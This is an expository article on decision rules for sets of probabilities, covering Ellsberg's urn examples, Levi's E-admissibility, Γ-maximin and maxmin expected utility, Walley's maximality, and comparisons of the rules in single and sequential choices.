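# Decision rules for sets of probabilities: maxmin expected utility, Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality

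## Sets of probabilities and Levi's E-admissibility, 1950 to 1980

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends on facts the agent does not know. The standard rule is to assign a probability to each possible state of the world and pick the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities it could yield. This requires a single probability distribution, but the evidence often does not determine one. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that numerical probabilities do not apply in such cases, now called cases of Knightian uncertainty. A less drastic response is to represent the agent's beliefs by a set of distributions. One option may then have the highest expected utility under some of the distributions and a different option under others, so maximising expected utility no longer settles what to choose.

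The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility as a rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities. The main alternatives are Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set, and the more permissive rules of maximality and interval dominance.

All of them share some vocabulary. Take a finite list of states, exactly one of which is true. A gamble, or act, is an option described by the utility it yields in each state. If a distribution p gives state s the probability p(s), the expected utility of a gamble f is

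E_p(f) = Σ p(s) f(s), summed over the states.

The credal set (Levi's term) is the set of distributions the agent treats as permissible. Theorists usually take it to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. The lower expectation of f is the smallest value of E_p(f) for any p in the set, and the upper expectation is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the agent's belief is the committee as a whole.

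### Ellsberg's two urns

The classic example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. A second urn holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the agent does not know the ratio. The agent can bet on black or red from either urn, winning $100 if the bet is right and nothing if it is wrong. Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but would rather bet on black from the first urn than on black from the second, and likewise for red. A small minority preferred the second urn.

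No single probability fits these preferences. Let q be the agent's probability of drawing black from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for a bet on black requires q < 0.5, but preferring it for a bet on red requires 1 − q < 0.5, so q > 0.5. Risk aversion can't explain the preferences either, because all four bets have the same two payoffs.

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and many of the answers came from fellow decision theorists. He wanted to know whether people stand by the pattern once they see that it conflicts with the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. A quick laboratory test would miss this. Savage had shown in 1954 that an agent whose preferences obey these axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution. Some respondents changed their choices to fit the axioms.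 Others kept theirs, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. Suspicion of a rigged urn is a poor explanation, since someone who suspects a shortage of black balls should be happy to bet on red. Ellsberg also considered a case where the agent had first drawn two balls from the unknown urn, one of each colour. This somewhat reduced the reluctance to bet on that urn, but the pattern remained.

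Suppose the agent counts every value of q from 0.3 to 0.7 as permissible, instead of a single value, and let dollars stand for utility. A bet on black from the unknown urn has expected utility 100q, which ranges from 30 to 70. A bet on red has expected utility 100(1 − q), which has the same range. Either bet on the known urn has expected utility 50 under every distribution in the set. An agent who ranks bets by their lowest expected utility therefore compares 50 with 30 and picks the known urn for both colours, as most people do.

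The agent's choice here depends on comparing worst *expectations*. The worst *payoff* is zero for all four bets, so, as Ellsberg pointed out, an agent who compared only worst payoffs would be indifferent among them. The credal set alone does not make an agent cautious, since one who went by upper expectations would compare 50 with 70 and side with the minority.

### Wald, Good and Savage

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the statistical procedure whose largest expected loss over the possible distributions is smallest. In terms of utility, this is the procedure whose lowest expected utility is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald's view that this is reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Wald treats these two conditions alike, but Levi's theory begins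 by distinguishing a prior that does not exist from one that is unknown.

The use of sets of probabilities to describe *belief* goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Good held that most subjective probabilities can be placed only within some interval. He later pictured a black box containing a precise probability function. The agent cannot look inside and knows the function only through judgements like "this is more likely than that". It is unclear whether Good thought the function really existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, some passages suggest it was only a calculating device.

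The third predecessor is Savage. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues find a precursor of Levi's rule in Savage's 1954 book, in an argument for rejecting an option. They connect this argument with cooperative decisions by a group. The connection is natural because a group whose members disagree about probabilities has a set of distributions, even if each member has only one.

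### Imprecise and indeterminate belief

Levi set out his own theory in the essay *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and at length in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). The theory rests on a distinction between two things that a set of distributions can mean. *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) explains this distinction using Good's black box.

On the first reading, belief is *imprecise*. The agent has one probability function, or is at least committed to having one, but has not fully identified it, and the set lists the candidates. On the second reading, belief is *indeterminate*. The agent may know their own belief state fully, but that state contains several distributions, all of them permissible for calculating expected utility. Levi thought indeterminate belief was often right, because settling on one distribution is arbitrary if the evidence does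 not favour it over the others. He adds that this would hold even for "superhumans" with no limits on memory or computation.

The sets of probabilities that represent imprecise and indeterminate belief can look identical, but they differ in how one choice commits the agent in later ones. Seidenfeld gives an example in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. Suppose an agent with merely imprecise belief finds two options equally good, and this can happen only at one value of some unknown probability. The agent has then revealed that value and has to use it in every other decision. An agent with indeterminate belief who finds both options admissible has not revealed any such value.

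Levi also required the credal set to be convex, though his argument for this is weaker. He reasoned that if an agent is torn between distributions p and q, every weighted average of them is a potential resolution of the conflict, which an agent who suspends judgement should not rule out in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement objects that averaging can lose a property that p and q share. Suppose two coin tosses are independent under both distributions, but the probability of heads on each toss is 0.2 under p and 0.8 under q. Under their even average, the probability of heads is 0.5 on each toss and the probability of two heads is 0.34, whereas independence would require 0.25.

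### E-admissibility and the security test

An option f is E-admissible in a menu of options if there is at least one p in the credal set such that E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every option g in the menu. The "E" stands for expectation. Different options may qualify under different distributions, but each needs a single distribution under which its expected utility is at least as high as that of every other option. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to maximising expected utility.

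Often several options are E-admissible, and the agent may then apply a second test to them. Levi's usual example is security, which means taking an E-admissible option whose lower expectation is highest. E-admissibility always comes first, so an option that fails it cannot be readmitted for being safe. The second test is optional, and Levi allowed alternatives, including other measures of security such as the worst payoff. He denied that using security is a form of pessimism. The agent turns to it as a further thing to care about once considerations of probability can no longer narrow the choice, without deciding that the worst distribution is the true one.

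Levi applied the two steps to Ellsberg's other example, a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent first chooses between $100 on red and $100 on black, and then, as a separate problem, between $100 on "red or yellow" and $100 on "black or yellow". The common answers are red and "black or yellow". Again no single probability fits these answers, because under any one probability, adding yellow to both bets leaves their order unchanged. In Levi's credal set, red has probability 1/3 and black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Both options are then E-admissible in each problem, so the first step rules out neither. Under the security test, the agent chooses red (lower expectation about $33, against $0 for black) and "black or yellow" (about $67, against $33 for "red or yellow"), which are the common answers.

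The result changes if the two problems are offered together as one choice among four pairs of bets. The commonly chosen pair and the opposite pair, black with "red or yellow", are both worth 100 under every distribution, so the security test no longer favors either one. Levi accepts this. Two separate choices and one joint choice are different decision problems, and the agent need not treat them alike.

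### An example with three options

The rule's most distinctive feature appears when there are three options. In an example from Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, there are two states, H1 and H2. The agent's probability x for H1 may be anything from 0 to 1, and dollars again count as utility. The options are two mirror-image gambles, G1 and G2, and R, which amounts to refusing both.

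| | Option | If H1 | If H2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | G1 | 55 | −45 | 100x − 45 |
| | G2 | −45 | 55 | 55 − 100x |
| | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2 | G1 | 45 | −55 | 100x − 55 |
| | G2 | −55 | 45 | 45 − 100x |
| | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In version 1, the expected utilities of G1 and G2 add up to 10 whatever x is, so the larger is always at least 5. G1 is best when x is 0.5 or more, and G2 is best when x is 0.5 or less. R is never best, so it is not E-admissible. In version 2, the two expected utilities add up to −10, so both can be negative. G2 is best up to x = 0.45, G1 is best from x = 0.55, and R is best in between, so all three options are E-admissible.

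The security test now gives different results in the two versions. In version 2 the lower expectations are −55 for each gamble and 0 for R, so the test picks R. In version 1 they are −45 for each gamble and 0 for R. R is again the safest option, but the first step has already eliminated it, and the test cannot break the tie between G1 and G2. Levi does not consider this a defect. An agent who is unsure about x in version 1 can still be sure that refusing both gambles is a mistake, because for *every* value of x at least one gamble has a higher expectation than R.

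### What the rule costs

If only G1 and R are on offer in version 1, R is best whenever x is below 0.45, so it is E-admissible. If only G2 and R are on offer, R is best whenever x is above 0.55, so it is E-admissible again. The agent may therefore choose R over G1 or over G2 in a pairwise choice, but is not permitted to choose R when all three are available.

A ranking could not produce that pattern, since an option that ranks at least as high as each of two others still does so when all three are available. The pattern violates what economists call property γ, under which an option that is admissible in each of several menus is also admissible in the menu that combines them. An observer therefore cannot work out what an E-admissible agent will accept from the larger menu by looking at the agent's choices between pairs. Adding the security test violates an even more basic condition, property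 α, under which an option acceptable in a large menu stays acceptable in any smaller menu that still includes it. From G1 and R alone, the test selects R and excludes G1, although G1 was acceptable when G2 was also on the menu.

Levi accepts all of this because he thinks the consistency conditions presuppose a ranking that the agent does not have. An agent who chooses an E-admissible option need only judge it best under one permissible distribution, not all of them, and does not promise to use the same distribution next time. The example supports his view that R should drop out of the larger menu. Any x that favours R over G1 makes G2 worth more than 10, and any x that favours R over G2 makes G1 worth more than 10, so R can be best only if one of the gambles is unavailable.

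Levi also considers a practical worry, which he takes from the statistician Peter Walley. An agent who faces the two pairs one after the other and chooses the safe option both times gets nothing, whereas G1 and G2 together would have paid 10 in either state. Levi replies that an agent who expects both choices should treat them as one problem and take both gambles. An agent who is unsure whether there will be a second choice can include that uncertainty in the calculation. For an agent who did not expect the second choice, Levi says only that there was nothing to worry about when making the first.

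## Maxmin expected utility and maximality, 1986 to 1991

Levi lets an agent use lower expectations only to choose among options that are already E-admissible. Under Γ-maximin, the agent compares all the available options and chooses one with the highest lower expectation. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, trace the name to the many writers who use Γ for the credal set. An option's lower expectation is its worst payoff if the set contains every possible distribution, and its ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one.

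Γ-maximin gives every option a single number and so ranks all of them. The agent's choices from different menus therefore follow the same ranking, which Levi's rule does not guarantee. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin considered this an advantage when they proposed Γ-maximin in 1982. The disadvantage is that in version 1 of Levi's three-option example, an agent who follows Γ-maximin refuses both gambles even though no distribution makes refusing best.

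Anyone applying Γ-maximin has to start with a set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead derived a set of distributions, along with a utility function, from an agent's preferences, assuming that these preferences satisfy certain axioms. Their theory, maxmin expected utility, ranks options by the same formula as Γ-maximin.

### The axioms

The setting comes from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963). An act assigns to each state a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with known chances. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g is the act that, in each state s, yields f(s) with chance α and g(s) with chance 1 − α. The notation f ≽ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g means strict preference, and f ~ g means indifference. All weights below lie strictly between 0 and 1.

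| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive |
| Certainty-independence | f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h, for every constant act h | Mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes their order |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β | No act is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else |
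| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f | Mixing two equally good acts never makes the agent worse off |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent between everything |

Most of these axioms are standard, but certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion depart from expected utility theory. The classical independence axiom has the same form as certainty-independence but allows h to be any act, not just a constant one. Gilboa and Schmeidler give two reasons for weakening it. A mixture with a constant act is easier to picture, so the agent is less likely to reverse a preference because of it. The full axiom also rules out a preference for hedging.

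The bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn illustrate hedging. The probability q of black is again anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so the $100 bets on black and on red each have a lower expectation of $30, and the agent is indifferent between them. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets gives an even chance of $100 whether the ball is black or red. Its expectation is therefore $50 whatever q is, and the agent strictly prefers it to either bet. Full independence rules out this preference, because it requires an agent who is indifferent between the two bets to stay indifferent after each is mixed half and half with the bet on black. Mixing the bet on black with itself changes nothing, so the agent would have to be indifferent between the bet on black and the mixture of the two bets.

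The violation can even reverse a strict preference. The agent prefers a sure 35 to the bet on black, which is worth 30, but mixing both half and half with the bet on red reverses this preference. The sure 35 becomes an act that yields 17.5 on black and 67.5 on red, with a lower expectation of 32.5 (at q = 0.7). The bet on black becomes the mixture worth 50, because the bet on red pays when the bet on black does not. Mixing with a constant act cannot reverse a preference, because a constant act yields the same on either color and so leaves the worst distribution unchanged. For example, half the bet on black and half a sure 40 yields 70 on black and 20 on red. The worst distribution is still q = 0.3, and the lower expectation is 35, halfway between 30 and 40.

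The mixture is a hedge in this example because the agent values it state by state, as if the coin were tossed after the ball is drawn. If the agent instead tossed the coin first and then valued the bet it selected, that bet would be worth 30 whichever way the coin landed.

### The theorem and its proof

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions such that

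f ≽ g exactly when min E_p[u(f)] ≥ min E_p[u(g)], with each minimum taken over all p in C.

The utility of a mixed lottery is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, and u is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The set C is unique exactly when non-degeneracy also holds. For an agent who is indifferent between everything, u is constant and any set fits. (If there are infinitely many states, the distributions need only be finitely additive: probabilities add up across finitely many exclusive events, but perhaps not across infinitely many.)

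The proof starts with constant acts. Among these, certainty-independence is the same as full independence, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the utility function u. Continuity and monotonicity guarantee that every act f has a certainty equivalent, a constant act that the agent likes exactly as much as f. Let a be the list of utilities that f yields in the various states, and let I(a) be the utility of f's certainty equivalent. The function I then represents the agent's preferences.

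Each axiom then gives I a property:

- Monotonicity means that I never falls when the utilities in a rise.
- Certainty-independence makes I scale with its argument, so I(ca) = cI(a) for positive c, and makes it additive in constants, so I(a + k) = I(a) + k if k is the same in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion yields I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If I(a) = I(b), a half-and-half mixture is at least as good as either act, and the inequality follows by scaling. If I(a) is larger, add the gap to b as a constant, apply the same argument, and subtract the constant again.

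A function that scales and satisfies this last inequality is called superlinear. The minimum of several expectations always has these properties. The remaining step is to prove the converse, that any I with these properties is such a minimum.

For any list b with I(b) > 0, the proof separates two convex sets. The first contains every list a with I(a) > 1. The second contains the lists that never exceed 1, the lists that never exceed b/I(b), and all mixtures of these. By the properties just listed, I is at most 1 on the second set, so the two sets do not overlap. A separation theorem then gives a flat boundary between them, which corresponds to a probability distribution P_b. The expectation of any list a under P_b is at least I(a), and it equals I(b) when a is b.

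Gilboa and Schmeidler collect the distributions P_b for all such b and take the closed convex hull, the smallest closed and convex set that contains them. Every distribution in this set gives every list b an expectation of at least I(b), and at least one gives exactly I(b), so I(b) is the minimum expectation over the set. Adding a constant to b first extends the argument to lists with I(b) ≤ 0. In the urn example, the bet on black gives q = 0.3 and the bet on red gives q = 0.7, so the hull contains every distribution with q from 0.3 to 0.7.

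Another separation argument shows that the set is unique. If two different sets represented the same preferences, some act would have a lower minimum expected utility under one set than under the other. But the act's certainty equivalent has the same utility under both sets, so the two minimums must be equal, which is a contradiction.

### What the set of priors means

The theorem does not show that C represents the agent's beliefs, because C is inferred entirely from choices, which depend on caution as well as belief. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that C can be too large or too small to represent those beliefs. It can be too large because an agent's preferences may fit the maxmin formula with many distributions even though a single probability accounts for how the agent ranks bets. Nehring's argument that it can also be too small rests on agents who rank acts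 by a weighted average of the lowest and highest expectations.

Suppose, for example, that an agent knows nothing about the urn, treats every q from 0 to 1 as permissible, and puts weight 0.7 on the lowest expectation and 0.3 on the highest. This agent values a bet on black at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30. A maxmin agent whose set runs from 0.3 to 0.7 assigns the same value as this agent to every gamble on the colour of the ball. Their choices among such gambles therefore cannot distinguish them, even though the first agent's beliefs are far less definite.

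Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, try to separate the two ingredients by putting the information into the model. Their agent ranks pairs (P, f), where f is an act and P is a set of distributions that the agent is told contains the true one. Axioms close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's then yield a maxmin formula in which the minimum runs over a set φ(P) that may differ from P. Two further axioms ensure that φ(P) lies inside P. The first says that under a single known distribution, the agent cares only about the probability of each outcome. The second says that if f is at least as good as g under each distribution in P taken singly, then f is at least as good as g under P.

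With still more axioms, φ(P) takes a specific form. The agent shrinks P towards a central point s(P), called the Steiner point, by a factor ε between 0 and 1:

φ(P) = (1 − ε)s(P) + εP.

At ε = 0 the agent maximises expected utility under the central distribution, and at ε = 1 it takes the minimum over everything the information allows. For an interval, the Steiner point is the midpoint. An agent with ε = 0.4 who is told nothing about the urn, so that P runs from 0 to 1, therefore acts on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent with ε = 1 who is told that the urn holds between 30 and 70 black balls acts on the same interval. An observer can distinguish the two by changing the information. If the first agent is told what the second was told, its interval narrows to 0.42 to 0.58.

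This also lets us compare two agents' caution. One agent is more averse to imprecision than another if it prefers a bet under a known distribution to the same bet under imprecise information whenever the other does. Gajdos and colleagues show that, under an added assumption about randomising devices, this holds exactly when the more averse agent's φ(P) contains the other's for every P. The two agents need not have the same attitude to risk.

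The method works best where someone can write the information down as a set, as in a laboratory. Nehring points out that people usually have hunches and common-sense knowledge that narrow their beliefs well beyond what the data imply. If φ(P) is smaller than P, the agent may be less cautious or may know more than P reflects. The shrinking formula avoids this problem only if the agent has no reason to favour one part of P over another.

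### Walley's maximality

Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) also starts from what an agent would accept, but does not require the agent to rank everything. Its basic quantity is the lower prevision, another name for the lower expectation. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley 1999) describes it as the highest price at which the agent finds a gamble worth buying. For the bet on black from the unknown urn, that price is 30. The upper expectation, 70, is the lowest price at which the agent would sell the bet.

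To compare two options f and g, Walley considers the gamble g − f, which yields the difference between them in each state. Its lower expectation is the most the agent would pay to exchange f for g. If this is positive, the agent would pay to make the exchange, so f should be rejected. An option f is maximal in a menu if no option g in the menu has a positive lower expectation for g − f. Equivalently, for each alternative g there must be some p in the credal set with E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g). This p may differ from one alternative to another, whereas E-admissibility requires a single p that satisfies the inequality for every alternative. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option need not be E-admissible.

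The lower expectation of a difference need not equal the difference between the two lower expectations. An agent who follows Γ-maximin chooses the bet on the known urn, worth 50, over the bet on black from the unknown urn. But the expected difference between the bets is 50 − 100q, which ranges from −20 to 20, so the agent would not pay to exchange either bet for the other, and both are maximal.

The difference in expected value between two bets can also settle a comparison that their separate ranges leave unclear. In Walley's example of a football match, the agent judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability of a win then runs from 1/3 to 1/2, and that of a draw from 1/4 to 1/2. A bet that pays 100 on a win is worth between 33.3 and 50, and one that pays 90 on a draw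 is worth between 22.5 and 45, so the ranges overlap. Yet a draw is never more likely than a win, so the first bet is always worth at least 3.3 more, and the agent should reject the second. An agent who had recorded only the two ranges of probability could not draw this conclusion.

Lower expectations are superlinear, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's function I, so the lower expectation of g is at least that of f plus that of g − f. If the lower expectation of g − f is positive, g therefore has a higher lower expectation than f, though the converse can fail. It follows that an option with the highest lower expectation in the menu is always maximal. Walley could so treat Γ-maximin as one optional way to choose among maximal options, while Gärdenfors and Sahlin required it.

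Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) presents the counterpart of maximality in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness, the assumption that the agent can compare any two acts, and weaken independence. Bewley drops completeness. If independence is kept in full, the agent then prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility under every distribution in a set. Nehring credits this result to both Bewley and Walley.

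Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) presents this as a safeguard against choices that are inconsistent over time. An agent that starts with a sure 50 keeps it under inertia, but might otherwise exchange it for the bet on black, and then exchange that bet for a sure 45, since neither exchange is clearly a mistake.

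Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) combine the complete and incomplete theories in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, where a single set of distributions generates two relations. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f does at least as well under every distribution, and "subjectively rational" if f's lower expectation is at least as high as g's.

### The dispute over mixtures

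Levi rejected maximality. His 1980 book allowed it in some special cases, but he withdrew this after criticism from Seidenfeld. His 1999 objection uses the two versions of the example with the gambles G1 and G2 and the refusal R. In both versions, each option does better than each of the others under some distribution, so all three are maximal, although R is E-admissible only in version 2. Levi argues that a rule that treats the two versions alike leaves out relevant information, because it uses only which option has the higher expectation in each pairwise comparison under each distribution, and not how large the expectations are. He compares choosing R in version 1 to believing a proposition that one has already ruled out.

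Walley had considered a similar example, and his answer was to add mixtures to the menu. In version 1, tossing a fair coin to choose between G1 and G2 is worth 5 in either state, and R is worth 0. The coin toss beats R under every distribution, so R is no longer maximal. In version 2, the same toss is worth −5, so R remains maximal. With mixtures available, maximality distinguishes the two cases, as E-admissibility does.

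More generally, if the menu contains every mixture of its options, the maximal options and the E-admissible options are the same. To see why, suppose that no distribution in the credal set makes f best. Then some option beats f under each distribution, though it may be a different option each time. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a single mixture beats f under all the distributions, so f is not maximal either. An option chosen by Γ-maximin from such a menu is therefore also E-admissible.

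Levi replied that menus rarely contain all mixtures of their options. If they usually did, he added, no one could ever face a choice between just two options, and economists could not infer preferences from such choices. Nehring disagrees because he finds it hard to see what could make a mixture unavailable when the agent can randomise mentally. On that view, a choice between two options is a choice among the two and all their mixtures, which greatly weakens Levi's second point.

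His first point is stronger. A mental coin toss is worth 5 in version 1 only if the agent abides by the result. An agent who tosses the coin and gets G1, but can still refuse both gambles, has the same three options as before. If the agent cannot commit to the result, the rules still disagree about version 1. Gärdenfors and Sahlin require R, Walley permits it, and Levi forbids it.

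## Comparing the rules in single and sequential choices, 2002 onwards

### One coin and six gambles

The rules are easiest to compare when an agent applies them all to the same set of options. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) compares them using a choice among six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads, p, may be anything from 0.28 to 0.70.

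| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Troffaes's comparison includes Γ-maximax, the optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin, under which the agent chooses an option with the highest upper expectation. It also includes interval dominance, under which the agent rejects an option only if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some alternative.

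| Rule | Gambles the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | 5 |
| Γ-maximax | 2 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

Gamble 5 has the highest lower expectation and gamble 2 the highest upper expectation, which determines the first two rows. Under interval dominance, the agent rejects any gamble whose upper expectation is below gamble 5's lower expectation of 2.35. Only gamble 4 meets this condition.

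Maximality also eliminates gamble 6. The range of gamble 6 overlaps that of every other gamble, but gamble 1 is always worth 0.3 − 0.4p more, which is at least 0.02 for every permissible p. Gamble 5 remains maximal because no single alternative is always better. At p = 0.28, gamble 5 is worth more than everything except gamble 2, and at p = 0.70 it is worth more than gamble 2. But gamble 5 is never the best of the six. Gamble 2 is best up to p = 0.4, gamble 3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and gamble 1 above 2/3, so only these three are E-admissible.

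Troffaes proves that most of this nesting holds in general, once the agent has discarded any option that some alternative matches in every state and beats in at least one. As before, E-admissible options and Γ-maximin choices are always maximal. The theorem adds the two newer rules:

- Every Γ-maximax choice is E-admissible. Under the distribution that gives the option its upper expectation, no alternative can be worth more, because no alternative has a higher upper expectation.
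- Every maximal option survives interval dominance. If an alternative's lower expectation were above the option's upper expectation, the alternative would be better under every distribution.

A Γ-maximin choice, by contrast, need not be E-admissible, as gamble 5 shows.

### More information and more computation

If the agent learns more and the credal set shrinks, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance may exclude more options but never allow one they previously excluded. Suppose the agent learns that p is at least 0.5. E-admissibility and maximality then allow only gambles 1 and 3, and interval dominance allows 1, 3 and 6. Γ-maximin, however, switches from gamble 5 to gamble 3, which it previously excluded, because gamble 3 is now worth at least 2.5. This is hardly a fault in a rule for choosing the safest option, since new evidence can change which option is safest. But it means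 that an option chosen by Γ-maximin on weak evidence may no longer be acceptable on better evidence.

The rules also differ in how much calculation they need. For n options, interval dominance requires n lower and n upper expectations, whereas maximality requires n² − n lower expectations of differences between options. For six options, that is 12 calculations versus 30. When there are finitely many states and constraints, each calculation is a linear program, which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. E-admissibility requires one linear program per option, each with n extra constraints. If the agent also wants to consider every mixture of options, the number of linear programs can rise to n!, or 720 for six options.

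Interval dominance takes little computation and never removes a maximal or E-admissible option, so Troffaes recommends it as a first filter. It is less useful for long sequences of decisions, because it does not work with dynamic programming, the method of solving a sequence from the last step backwards.

### Mixtures and commitment

Troffaes doubts that gamble 5 should count as acceptable. Suppose the agent randomizes, taking gamble 2 with probability 20% and gamble 3 with probability 80%. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 on tails, so the mixture beats gamble 5 by 0.05 under every distribution. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. Under some permissible distribution, no available option has a higher expectation than the E-admissible one, and a mixture's expectation is an average of the expectations of its parts, so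 it cannot be higher either.

When the menu includes every mixture of its options, maximality and E-admissibility coincide if the credal set is closed, but Schervish and colleagues show that they can differ if it is not. In their example, an option g is never better than a constant option f, and ties with it only along one edge of the set. A third option beats both along part of that edge. If the credal set leaves out the rest of the edge, g is no longer best under any distribution in the set, so it is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because no single option or mixture beats it under every distribution in the set.

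The agent must also abide by the result, as with the coin toss between G1 and G2. If the device selects gamble 3, an agent who follows Γ-maximin and can still take gamble 5 will switch to it, because the lower expectation of gamble 3 is only 2.28. The agent also switches if the device selects gamble 2, and so ends up with 2.35 either way, despite having planned for 2.4.

### Seidenfeld's sequential example

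Seidenfeld used this kind of reversal to argue against Γ-maximin in *A Contrast Between Two Decision Rules for Use with (Convex) Sets of Probabilities* (2004). For example, suppose an event E has a probability anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and a fair coin is independent of E. A ticket costs 0.35 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E occurs, or if it lands tails and E does not occur. An agent who does not buy it receives 0.05 for certain.

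1. Before the toss, the ticket's chance of paying is 0.5 whatever the probability of E. Buying it is worth 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 under every distribution, so the agent plans to buy.
2. Suppose the agent sees the coin land heads before paying. The ticket is now simply a bet on E, with a lower expectation of 0.25. After the price, that is −0.10, so the agent declines and takes 0.05.
3. If the coin lands tails, the ticket is a bet against E. Its lower expectation is again 0.25, and the agent again declines.
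4. An agent who foresees this knows that looking at the coin first leads to 0.05, while deciding without looking is worth 0.15. The agent therefore refuses a free look at the coin, and would even pay up to 0.10 to avoid it.

An agent who maximises expected utility under one probability, and updates it by conditioning, never expects to lose by looking before choosing. E-admissibility handles the example better than Γ-maximin does. After heads, the expected value of buying ranges from −0.10 to 0.40, so both buying and declining are E-admissible, and the agent is allowed, but not required, to carry out the plan. But if the agent then applies Levi's security test, they will decline, as they would under Γ-maximin.

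Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, argue that such reversals come from confusing two games. In both, a bookie picks the distribution in the credal set that is worst for the agent, but in one the bookie picks before anyone sees the new information, and in the other afterwards. In their example, the agent sees a signal and then predicts a variable that equals 1 with probability 2/3. The connection between the signal and the variable is completely unknown. If the bookie picks first, the agent should ignore the signal and always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. If the bookie picks after seeing the signal, the probability that the variable equals 1 could be anything, so the agent can do no better than guess at random, which is wrong half the time.

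In the ticket example, a bookie who picks first must settle on one probability for E, and buying is right both before and after the toss. A bookie who picks later can choose 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails, which makes buying a mistake from the start. The agent has no reason to change plans in either game. Grünwald and Halpern also show that planning ahead and deciding after updating never conflict if the set is rectangular and every distribution in it gives every possible observation a positive probability. A set is rectangular if any permissible probabilities for the observation can go with any permissible beliefs after each result. The set in the ticket example is not rectangular, because E must have the same probability after heads as after tails.

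This explains the reversal but does not fully defend Γ-maximin. The toss does not affect E, so the game in which the bookie picks first fits the example better. In that game, the agent should buy the ticket even after seeing the coin. To do so, the agent must apply Γ-maximin to the whole plan and not reapply it to the updated credal set.

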